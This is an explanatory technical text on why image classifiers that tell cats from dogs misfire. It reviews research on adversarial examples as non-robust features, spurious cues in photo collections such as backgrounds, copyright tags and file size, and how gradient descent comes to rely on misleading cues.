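The second network classified most of the ImageNet test photos correctly, even though it had seen dogs labelled "dog" only when the random choice happened to give them that label. If the alterations were only flaws in the first network, the second would have learned a rule that fails on real photos. The pattern that the program added to push a dog photo towards "cat" must therefore resemble something in real cat photos.

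The shifted labels make the test harder because everything visible in the training photos suggests the wrong answer. A network that had learned to answer "cat" whenever it detected a dog's head would mislabel every dog in the test. The 64.4% score should be read with caution, since 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes in the nine groups are dogs, and a program that always answered "dog" might score about 58%. But only about a tenth of the shifted training photos would have been labelled "dog", so the network had no reason to favour that answer. CIFAR-10 doesn't have this problem, and the 43.7% score there is well above the 10% expected from guessing.

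The experiment also offers a possible explanation for why adversarial examples made for one network can fool another, which is that networks trained on similar photos would learn similar faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on photos altered to mislead a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from those photos were also the ones whose normally trained copies changed their answers most often when shown adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

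None of this measures how much an ordinary classifier relies on such patterns. The texture experiments raised the same distinction between what a network can use and what it needs. The accuracies are also averages over nine or ten classes, so they don't show how well the second network separated cats from dogs.

### Bugs as well as features

The online journal Distill published a set of comments on the experiment in 2019, with replies from the original group.

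One concern was that the alterations might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how this could happen. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the alterations can shift it by up to 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature's original values average out and don't help a new network predict the labels. But each photo's feature has also shifted by 0.1 towards its new label, and a network could learn from that.

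Goh (2019) measured this effect in *Robust Feature Leakage*. He took ten robust features from a simple classifier for CIFAR-10 and trained a weighted sum of them on the altered photos. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary photos, so a fair part of the 63.3% in the table could come from visible features. With shifted labels, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing, which makes the shifted version better evidence despite its lower accuracy in the table.

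Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the alterations weren't necessary. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, ran it on the training photos and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered photos scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the first network, so the second partly copies it.

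Engstrom and colleagues accept that the second network does a kind of copying, but reply that it copies features, which must be useful for it to do well on real photos. In their example, the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network can learn the same association from that mistake. The green is easy to see, so Wallace's result does show that a network can learn from wrong labels without using anything invisible. In the relabelled dog photos, however, the experimenters chose each label before altering the photo, and only the small alteration links the label to the photo.

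In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) raised the most informative objection by building adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing. He altered each photo so that one network gave the chosen wrong label while ten others, trained from different random weights, still gave the correct one. This should cancel any pattern the networks share.

| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
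|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the chosen label | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| A freshly trained network gives it too | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy on ordinary photos after training on them with shifted labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |

The last score is below chance because the new network learned the visible animals together with their wrong labels. Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the images contain no faint patterns. He trained one to tell black squares from white ones, on images with some pixel noise and a tenth of the labels wrong. Once the network had fitted the wrong labels too, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image, although a simple classifier could have withstood a change of 0.9.

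Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's flaws won't remove those. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer to other networks, and that networks don't learn useful features from training on them. This fits the idea that transfer depends on useful features.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) examined how common each kind is. They first repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got accuracies similar to the original results, 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. Then they trained four more copies of a network from different random weights and measured how far an alteration moved the copies' average output. They divided this by the typical difference in output between ordinary photos of the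 two classes. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the class had really changed, and a score near 0 means the alteration exploits a quirk of one network.

When pixel values could change by at most 1 in 255, 64% of the successful alterations scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at a limit of 5 and to 0.2% at a limit of 8. The smallest adversarial changes are therefore often bugs, while larger ones, still faint to a person, mostly use patterns the copies share.

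The two kinds of adversarial example also react differently to ordinary editing. Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the altered photos and shifted their colours. Standard adversarial examples kept the wrong label 95% of the time, while 86% of those built with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct one. Patterns that survive cropping and rotation are more like ordinary visual features than people would expect if they heard them called "noise".

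### Networks trained in other ways

A pattern could predict labels well and still be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly the robust features of a network trained on labels and the other mainly non-robust ones. They then trained new networks on each version in four ways: predicting labels, matching different views of the same photo, filling in hidden patches and removing added noise. To score each network, they trained a weighted sum of its activations to name the class, then divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from a network trained the same way on ordinary photos.

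Robust features kept at least 79.1% of the normal accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features worked well in training with labels, but kept only 30.7% under the worst of the other methods. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different designs trained on labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

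This weakens the idea that the patterns are a basic part of what makes a photo a photo of a cat. It does less to weaken the claim that classifiers rely on them, because cat and dog classifiers are usually trained on labels and can still rely on a shortcut that raises their accuracy on new photos. A classifier that reuses a network trained without labels, such as DINO, may rely on different patterns.

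### Altered pictures shown to people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are blind to these patterns in an experiment that included cats and dogs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, they altered photos to mislead ten networks at once, after adding a step that blurs the image roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. The 38 participants saw each photo for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by flickering random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons. The alterations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255 in the main test, much more than in the work on networks. People could notice the changes, but with enough time they generally still recognised the animal.

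Any disturbance makes a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the experimenters also showed photos with the same change added upside down. Flipping the change keeps the amount of disturbance the same, but the change no longer lines up with the photo. Flipping also removed nearly all of the effect on networks. On two networks that had not been used to make the changes, the upright versions succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

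Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial photos than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the flipped versions. The second count is weak evidence by itself, since chance alone would produce 22 or more about 9% of the time. A test on all the individual answers found a clearer difference (p < 0.001).

Another condition used photos of neither animal, with slightly larger changes of up to 40 out of 255. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Their answers matched the direction of the alteration more often than chance would predict. Poor image quality can't explain this result, because it wouldn't make people prefer one wrong answer to the other.

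Later experiments gave people longer to look and used much fainter changes (Google DeepMind, 2024). Participants compared two altered pictures and chose the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, one of the researchers reports that changing pixel values by at most 2 out of 255 biased people's choices by about 2 to 3%, and that larger changes had a stronger effect.

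People are therefore somewhat sensitive to these patterns, even when they can't say what differs between two pictures. The effect on people is tiny compared with that on networks. In the tests by Crawford and colleagues, alterations limited to 3 out of 255 cut an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.1% to 3.7%. The alterations in the human experiments were also designed to mislead several networks at once, which favours patterns that many visual systems respond to. Alterations that exploited a quirk of only one network would probably not affect people.

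### Training on altered photos

Adversarial training tries to stop a network from using non-robust features. Before each update, the program alters the photos in the batch to raise the loss as much as the limit allows, but keeps their correct labels. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photos. If L(x, y) is the loss on photo x with label y, adversarial training minimises

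average of the largest value of L(x + δ, y) over all allowed changes δ

Under this rule, relying on a faint pattern hurts the network if an allowed change can reverse that pattern, so the network has to depend more on features that survive such changes. The table shows results for CIFAR-10. The two studies set different limits on the changes, so results are comparable only within each study.

| Study and test photos | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
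|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, unaltered | 95.3% | 90.8% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, altered | 0% | 70.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues, unaltered | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues, altered | 0.7% | 61.6% |

Losing four to six points on unaltered photos is only a rough indication of how much non-robust features add once visible ones are available, because adversarial training also makes the task harder in other ways. On handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues even found that it slightly reduced errors on unaltered images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

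Adversarial training also changes the features. In the 2026 study, an attacker needed changes about four times as large to manipulate the features of the adversarially trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues found that, on digits, the weights became more localised and easier to interpret. Images that Li, Wang and colleagues generated from robust features resembled natural photos, while those generated from non-robust features looked like noise.

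Ilyas and colleagues argue that methods which force explanations to look natural hide features that an ordinary network uses. They say that clearer pictures require changing how the network is trained as well as how the pictures are made. Their argument applies to the speckle that appears in feature visualisation without constraints, which *Feature Visualization* treated as a kind of cheating.

Adversarial training has not solved the problem. The network that scored 61.6% on altered photos in the 2026 study was trained for changes of about that size. Doubling the limit on the size of the changes reduced its accuracy to 14.2%, and doubling it again reduced it to 1.4%. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that convolutional networks are normally vulnerable to small changes.

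Crawford and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. At the smallest limit, this reduced the share of successful alterations that were mostly bugs from 64% to 28%. The change needed to manipulate the shared patterns stayed the same, as one would expect if those patterns come from the photos rather than from a defect in the network.

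Removing the patterns from the photos is also difficult. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training photos to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. A network trained in the ordinary way on these photos classified 21.9% of altered test photos correctly, up from 0%. With a different kind of limit, Crawford and colleagues got only 2.0% and found that the new network again relied on fragile patterns. Their explanation is that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, which ordinary training can learn separately.

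## The view that networks rely on accidents of the photo collection

A spurious cue is a feature of the training photos that tends to appear with a label but is not part of the animal, such as a sofa behind the cats or a lawn under the dogs. On this view, classifiers rely on such cues because training rewards the use of anything that predicts the label. Most of the cues are easy to see once someone points them out, unlike the faint patterns in adversarial examples. There is good evidence that networks can use them, both from photo sets that researchers built to test this and from accidental cues in standard collections. It is less clear how much an ordinary cat and dog classifier depends on them.

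### Sorting Asirra by file size

Asirra's photos contained a cue of this kind. In *Side-channel attack on labeling CAPTCHAs*, Hernandez-Castro, Ribagorda and Saez (2009) sorted 24,998 files from its public collection, half of them cats, using only statistics of the bytes in each file, without examining the image content. Their simplest rule classified files of 32,137 bytes or less as cats and larger files as dogs, and it was right for 57.8% of the photos.

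The rule chose "cat" too often, so it got 72% of the cats right but only 44% of the dogs. It still did slightly better than a classifier based on colour counts, which Asirra's designers had built to test their own system and which scored 56.9%. The rule would pass the 12-photo test about once in 720 attempts, compared with once in 4,096 for guessing.

Making all of Asirra's files the same size would not have solved the problem. Without file size, a more complicated rule based on three other byte statistics still scored 56.9%. When Hernandez-Castro and colleagues also removed the most informative of those three, a classifier using the remaining statistics scored 54.2%.

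A JPEG file is larger when the picture has larger dimensions or more fine detail. The difference in file size between dog and cat photos may come from the backgrounds, if shelter workers photographed more dogs on grass and more cats on smooth bedding, or it may come from the fur. A rule that tells the animals apart by file size works the same way whatever the cause.

An image classifier never receives the file size. The program decodes the photo and usually rescales it to fixed dimensions, so the network could use only what made the file large, such as fine detail. The rule therefore shows that Asirra's photos contain a cue that works without recognizing the animal, but it doesn't show that any particular network uses that cue.

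### Sofas, shelves and surfboards

Researchers can test whether a network uses a cue by controlling which cue goes with which label in training and then removing that pairing in the test. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) did this with the settings in which people photograph cats and dogs. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photos with a list of the objects in each one. A program can use these lists to select sets of photos, such as cats with sinks or dogs with surfboards.

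They also measured how far apart two settings are, starting from the photos the two sets share:

overlap = photos in both sets / photos in the smaller set

If 100 cat photos contain a sink, 60 contain a tap and 45 contain both, the overlap is 45/60 = 0.75. A program then plots each set as a point, with sets that overlap more placed closer together, so the distance between two points measures how different the settings are.

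In the main cat and dog test, the cats in the training photos always appeared with sofas or beds, and the test set was 129 photos of dogs with shelves. The training set always had 400 photos, and only the setting of its dogs changed.

| Training dogs appear with | Distance from the test setting | Test dogs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| Bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
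| Benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| Boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

In the last row, the network labelled 98 of the 129 dogs as cats. That is much worse than guessing, so a failure to learn what dogs look like can't be the whole explanation. Something about the photos pushed the network towards "cat", and the obvious candidate is the indoor setting, which appeared only with cats in the training photos.

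Other differences may have contributed. Dogs on boats are probably smaller in the frame than dogs at home. The test also contains no cats, so it can't rule out that the network favours "cat" whenever a photo is unfamiliar. A version of the test in *HSFM* (2026) addresses this second problem by using 201 cats and 259 dogs, all pictured with shelves.

Liang and Zou also ran a less extreme test, in which most of the training cats were indoors and most of the training dogs were outdoors. They kept the training set at 1,700 photos and varied the share of exceptions. The test photos were balanced.

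| Share of outdoor cats and indoor dogs in training | Accuracy on all test photos | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

A network that used only the setting would get all the exceptions wrong and score 50% overall. This network averaged 75.9%, even with only 17 exceptions to learn from, so it was using the animal as well. But its accuracy in the worst group was close to chance. The average does not show this, and the score on an ordinary test set with the same 1% of exceptions would barely reflect it.

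In a further experiment, Liang and Zou trained a network on 26 sets of cat and dog photos and recorded how each weight update changed the loss on other sets. Training on indoor cats tended to make the network worse at indoor dogs, and vice versa, as one would expect if it was treating "indoors" as evidence about the animal. The network correctly labelled 98.1% of cats beside taps and 96.6% of dogs with frisbees even when those sets were left out of training. This may be because taps usually appear with cats and frisbees with dogs, but the animals in these photos may also be easy to see.

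### Bright dogs and dark cats

A spurious cue can also be part of the animal's appearance. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) sorted the 25,000 Kaggle photos by hand into bright animals, dark animals and others, such as Dalmatians, that fit neither group. One training set contained 10,047 photos of bright dogs and dark cats, and the other contained 6,738 photos of dark dogs and bright cats. In either set, brightness alone predicts every label.

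Kim and colleagues started with a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further on one set and tested it on the other, where the pairing is reversed. They also tested it on Kaggle's 12,500 ordinary test photos. The labels for those photos are not public, so they used the predictions of a network trained on all 25,000 training photos as labels.

| Training photos | Ordinary test photos | Reversed pairing |
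|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs and dark cats | 92.5% | 75.0% |
| Dark dogs and bright cats | 85.2% | 66.5% |

Reversing the pairing of brightness and animal lowered the network's accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points. The two networks tended to give opposite answers on the same photo, each following the pairing it had learned. But a classifier that used only brightness would get every reversed photo wrong, and the first network got three quarters of them right, even though brightness alone was enough to classify its training photos.

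Kim and colleagues attribute the good part of this result to the earlier training on ImageNet, which had already given the network features for recognising animals. They also trained and tested on grey versions of the photos. This raised the first network's score on the reversed pairing to 83.7%, but a grey photo of a black cat is still dark, so much of the cue remained.

Later studies made the test more informative. *Network Randomization* (2019) started from random weights, so ImageNet features could not help. *CosFairNet* (2024) used training sets in which about 1% or 5% of the animals break the pairing, which is closer to how accidental cues occur in real collections.

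### A copyright tag on the horses

In these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Finding a cue that nobody planted is harder. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos in 20 classes. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

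They compared two classifiers that found horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. The first used hand-designed features that describe small patterns of edges in different areas of the photo, much like the fur half of the Oxford pet classifier. The second was a neural network first trained on ImageNet.

For each photo, the researchers made an attribution map by dividing the classifier's score among the inputs that had contributed to it, working backwards step by step until every pixel had a share. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. Many of the other classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a copyright tag from the website that supplied them.

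The maps suggested that the classifier used the tag, and editing the photos confirmed it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photo, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's output, so this well-known example is not evidence that neural networks rely on copyright tags, although people sometimes cite it that way.

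The neural network had a different weakness. It needed square images, so the program filled the space around each photo by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes, this usually extended the sky in plain blue bands. The network had learned to use these bands as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed substantially when the researchers filled the space differently.

People who inspected the maps one at a time had missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it by shrinking all the maps for a class to 20 by 20 values and having a program group the similar ones. Each group then stands for one way of reaching the label. For the horse photos and the older classifier, this gave four groups, based on the horse and rider, the hurdles at riding events, and the tag in upright and in wide photos. A person has to look at only a few examples from each group, but still has to decide whether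 what the map highlights belongs to the class. (Attribution maps also play a part in the story of a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow, which a later section examines.)

### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Many cat and dog classifiers start from networks trained on ImageNet, which makes it more relevant here than PASCAL VOC. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious cues. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to avoid speckle in their feature visualisations.

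For every training photo of, say, a hummingbird, Neuhaus and colleagues wrote down each term of the final weighted sum. They then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of lists varies, to rewrite the score as

score for "hummingbird" = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … + constant

Each α is the contribution of one activation pattern that is stronger in some hummingbird photos than in others. One of these patterns represents red plastic hummingbird feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the training photos for the class and partly visible in another 15%.

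To find such cases, they used feature visualisation to make a picture for each pattern, starting from a plain grey image and changing it to raise the pattern's α. For each class, they kept the ten patterns whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. A person then looked at each picture next to the five training photos with the highest α and their attribution maps. If all of these pointed to something other than the object, the person marked the pattern as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 spurious patterns in 233 classes.

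To test the networks on real photos, Neuhaus and colleagues searched for ones that contained a feeder but no hummingbird, mostly in a collection of nine million images. The adversarially trained network and three ordinary ones labelled the photos they chose "hummingbird". Two of these photos showed bees sitting on the feeder, and the networks still labelled them "hummingbird" although ImageNet has a class for bees.

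These photos show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label, but not that it usually is. The researchers had selected photos that all four networks got wrong, so these examples can't be used to estimate how many feeder photos the networks would get right.

### How newer networks compare

Neuhaus and colleagues then built a test set for comparing networks, with 75 photos for each of 100 spurious cues. Every photo shows the cue without the object, and at least two of the four original networks had mislabelled it. A network's score is the probability that a photo of the class gets a higher value for that class than a photo with only the cue. If three hummingbird photos get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and two feeder photos get 0.5 and 0.2, the hummingbird photo has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 5/6 ≈ 0.83. A score of 1 means the network always separates the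 two kinds of photo, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

The networks date from 2022 or earlier. All of those in the table were last trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but some were trained on other images first.

| Network | Earlier training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | None | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | None | 0.803 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 0.910 |
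| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | None | 0.850 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | Larger ImageNet, about 21,000 classes | 0.917 |
| CLIP transformer (ViT-L) | Images paired with text | 0.912 |
| EVA | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.919 |

More varied training helped, and one reason may be that the larger ImageNet has classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network trained on it has a better label for them. Learning from captions or from hidden patches worked no better than learning from the larger set of labels. Every network still had the problem to some degree, and some cues, such as the American flag for "flagpole", remained strong in nearly all of them.

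The adversarially trained network has the lowest score, although such training makes features look more natural. The small image changes used in adversarial training can't remove something as large and obvious as a bird feeder. The comparison is also unfair to this network because Neuhaus and colleagues used it to find the cues. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos was only 57.4%, so it may have had no better evidence to use.

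### Tigers among the tiger cats

One accident in ImageNet involves its "tiger cat" class. A tiger cat is a striped domestic cat, and ImageNet has a separate class for tigers. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used a program to change photos of other animals until a classifier labelled them "tiger cat". Features of a tiger's face appeared in the changed photos.

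The method resembles feature visualisation but starts from a photo and uses an image generator to keep the result realistic. Each step moves the image in a direction that raises the probability of the chosen class, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. With an ordinary classifier, this alone produces almost invisible changes, as in an adversarial example. Augustin and colleagues therefore took the direction from an adversarially trained network and adjusted it to lie within 30 degrees of the direction for the classifier they wanted to explain. The visible changes may partly reflect the second network or the generator, so any explanation they suggest needs further testing.

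Augustin and colleagues looked at the training photos for "tiger cat" and found tigers among them. Whoever assembled the class had evidently accepted pictures that matched the name but showed the wrong animal. The two ordinary classifiers the researchers tested, a ConvNeXt and a transformer, had both learned to associate tigers with the label.

This accident differs from a sofa or a feeder because the network learned it from incorrect labels. It would probably have little effect on a cat and dog classifier built from such a network, because a tiger's face is still much better evidence for a cat than for a dog. Flowers also appeared in images that the same method changed towards "bee", and the training photos for that class often show a flower much larger than the bee.

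### From a cue in the photos to a different answer

The file-size rule shows that the photos contain a cue. A picture or an attribution map can suggest that a network encodes a cue, meaning that some of its activations depend on whether the cue is there. Only changing the photo, such as by adding a copyright tag to a picture of a car, shows that the cue affects the network's answer.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, illustrate the difference between encoding a cue and using it. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and replaced its final weighted sums, which use 2,048 activations for each class, with sums that use only about 20 to 30. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. The rest of the network stayed the same, so both versions encode the same things.

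For each activation in the shorter sums, people saw photos from two classes that activated it strongly. They described what the photos had in common and judged whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. One activation responded to chain-link fences and counted towards "ballplayer" (a baseball player). Another responded to water and counted towards "snorkel".

Wong and colleagues then edited photos of other things to add a fence or some water. This consistently changed the label given by the version with short sums, but it changed the original version's label in only some cases, presumably because hundreds of other activations could outweigh the one for fences.

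A cue can also contribute to errors even if it has little effect on average. Setting a single activation to zero corrected the label in more than 30% of the mistakes made by the version with short sums.

### Whether a sofa is evidence for a cat

Cats do sit on sofas, so it is not obvious that a classifier makes a mistake when it counts a sofa in favour of "cat". Suppose that cats and dogs are equally common in a collection, and that a sofa appears in 20% of the cat photos and 5% of the dog photos. Then

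p(cat | sofa) = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8

Ignoring the sofa would throw away real information. If the sofa favors "cat" by 4 to 1 and the animal is clearly visible and looks 100 times more like a dog than a cat, the odds for "cat" are 4 to 100, or a probability of about 4%, so the sofa hardly matters. If the photo is blurred and the animal looks only twice as much like a dog, the odds are 4 to 2, and "cat" becomes the better answer. (This assumes that what the animal looks like doesn't depend on whether it is on a sofa.) A person would reason similarly. The calculation goes wrong when the classifier is used in a place where dogs are on sofas just as often as cats, because it still counts the sofa as 4 to 1 evidence for "cat" when the sofa no longer helps tell them apart.

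Kim and colleagues define bias in a way that reflects this. They use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label. In their definition, a cue is a bias if

I(cue; label) in training ≫ I(cue; label) in the test ≈ 0

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, a useless cue provides 0 bits of information about the label, and one that fully determines the label provides 1 bit. Asirra's file-size rule provides about 0.02 bits. Knowing whether a photo was taken indoors provides about 0.92 bits in the MetaShift training set with 1% exceptions, and none in the balanced test. On this definition, whether a sofa is a biased cue depends on where the classifier will be used, which can't be determined from the training photos.

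*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) used eleven training sets, in which the share of dogs with dark fur rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and the share of cats with light fur rose equally. At 0% and 100%, all the dogs had one shade of fur and all the cats had the other, so nothing in the photos or labels determined whether a training program was supposed to learn the animal or the shade.

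Wong and colleagues used a simpler criterion, counting a pattern as spurious if people judged it to be part of the surroundings. They chose it because people can check it easily, but it doesn't always give the result one would want. It doesn't count the brightness of fur as spurious, because fur is part of the animal, even though that brightness was an accident of how Kim and colleagues chose their photos. It does count a lead as spurious, but people put leads on dogs far more often than on cats nearly everywhere, so a classifier that used leads would usually be right.

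Neuhaus and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features are difficult to define properly and distinguish degrees instead. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but also appears without it. It is spurious if the classifier uses it to identify the class, and harmful if it is enough to produce the label when the object isn't in the photo. They accept that people also use context to become more confident, so they don't consider every spurious feature harmful.

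Their test for harm doesn't carry over directly to a classifier with only two labels. Such a classifier has to answer "cat" or "dog" even when shown an empty sofa, and since both are wrong, "cat" is a reasonable guess. A dog on a sofa is a better test because one of the answers is correct and the animal is visible. Neuhaus and colleagues describe a similar case in which jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks labelled many fountains "fireboat". The MetaShift dogs beside shelves are the closest equivalent for pets.

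## How training takes up a misleading cue, and how the reliance is reduced

A sofa is useful evidence when the animal in the photo is blurred, but networks also use misleading cues when a perfectly reliable one is available. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, traced this to gradient descent and to how photos are spread around the boundary between the labels. Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the reliance, though they tested most of them on birds, faces and cars. The most effective methods require knowing the cue beforehand.

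### One step of gradient descent

Take a classifier that receives only two numbers for each photo. Let the label y be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The first number describes the animal's shape and always equals y. The second describes the background. It has size 3 and agrees with the label in 95% of photos, so it is 3y in those and −3y in the rest. The classifier computes

score = w × shape + v × background

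and answers "cat" if the score is positive. With labels of 1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss takes a form known as the logistic loss:

L = ln(1 + e^(−y × score))

Both weights start at zero, so every photo gets a probability of 0.5. The first update to each weight is then half the average of y times the input. For shape that average is 1, and for the background it is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3 = 2.7. One step of size 1 gives

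w = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

v = 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35

A cat on the wrong background now scores 0.5 − 3 × 1.35 = −3.55, and the classifier labels it "dog". It mislabels every photo with the wrong background, although shape alone would have given the right answer.

The background determined the label because it is large. If its size were 1, its weight after the first step would be 0.45 and the same cat would score 0.05, just enough to be classified as a cat.

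### A correction that takes very long

Later steps start to correct the error, because the misclassified photos now have by far the largest loss. The second step raises the shape weight to 0.56 and lowers the background weight to 1.23. At this rate, the classifier needs 23 steps before it correctly classifies the photos with the wrong background.

Earlier theorems establish where training is heading. If a weighted sum can separate the two labels, gradient descent on this loss gradually brings the weights into the same proportions as the largest-margin solution. This is the shortest list of weights (the one with the smallest sum of squares) for which y × score is at least 1 on every training photo. The example has two kinds of photo, so there are two conditions:

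w + 3v ≥ 1

w − 3v ≥ 1

Adding the two conditions gives 2w ≥ 2, so w ≥ 1. The shortest solution, which has the largest margin, is therefore w = 1 and v = 0, and it ignores the background completely. This result doesn't depend on the 95% figure, and a single exception in the whole collection would be enough to produce it. Without any exceptions, only the first condition remains, and the shortest solution becomes w = 0.1 and v = 0.3, which relies mostly on the background.

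Gradient descent approaches this solution very slowly. In the example, the background weight levels off near 0.49, while the shape weight grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The background contributes about 24% as much to the score as the shape does after 1,000 steps, and about 11% as much after a million.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this failure statistical skew. They proved that, when nothing else favours the background, its share shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Their upper bound on this share is also proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of photos in which the cue agrees with the label. Raising agreement from 60% to 95% makes this factor about seven times as large.

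To isolate the effect in real networks, researchers made copies of each training image, adding a cue that matched the label to some and one that contradicted it to others. They then duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new conditions on the margin, so any extra reliance on the cue had to come from the imbalance alone. Networks trained on the unbalanced sets relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for the small photos of CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network trained on the balanced set also relied on it somewhat, so there are probably other causes.

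### When the exceptions are easy to fit

In the example, every animal's shape is equally clear. Real cats curl up, turn away or hide behind a chair leg. Suppose that one cat on the usual background is curled up and has a shape value of only 0.2, while the few animals on the wrong background all have clear shapes. The conditions become

0.2w + 3v ≥ 1

w − 3v ≥ 1

Without the background, the classifier needs w = 5 to satisfy the first condition. With it, w = 1.67 and v = 0.22 are enough, and the weight vector is about a third as long. The largest-margin solution therefore uses the background, and further training does not remove this reliance. A curled-up cat on the wrong background scores 0.33 − 0.67 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it "dog".

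Nagarajan and colleagues call this geometric skew and have evidence that it is common. On digits and on CIFAR-10, the shortest weight vector that fits the training images gets longer as images are added. They suspect this happens because larger collections contain more hard cases, such as curled-up cats. The many ordinary photos then include more of them than the few exceptions do, so the shortest weight vector that fits every photo uses the background for the ordinary ones and a modest shape weight for the exceptions.

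Let ρ be the length of the weights needed to fit the exceptions alone, divided by the length needed to fit all the photos, in both cases without the background. For a background of size 1, the theorem gives

1 − 2√ρ ≤ v ≤ 1/ρ − 1

If ρ is 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6. If ρ is 1, the exceptions are as hard to fit as the whole collection, and the background gets no positive weight. The theorem applies to weighted sums of fixed features, so the argument is only informal for deep networks.

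### Blue cats and green dogs

Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using tinted Asirra photos. They made 99.9% of the training photos bluish and 0.1% greenish, and chose the tint without regard to the label, so the colour did not help predict the animal. When they tested the network on greenish photos only, its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points.

Their explanation depends on how they made the tints. They left the red channel empty and divided one greyscale picture between green and blue. In a bluish photo, a pixel of brightness 200 becomes 10 in green and 190 in blue, and in a greenish photo it becomes 190 in green and 10 in blue. The two channels add up to 200 either way, so the tint would not affect a classifier that used the sum. But blue minus green is 180 in the bluish photo and −180 in the greenish one. In nearly all the training photos,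 the difference shows the animal as well as the sum does, but in the greenish ones it shows a negative of the animal, with light and dark reversed.

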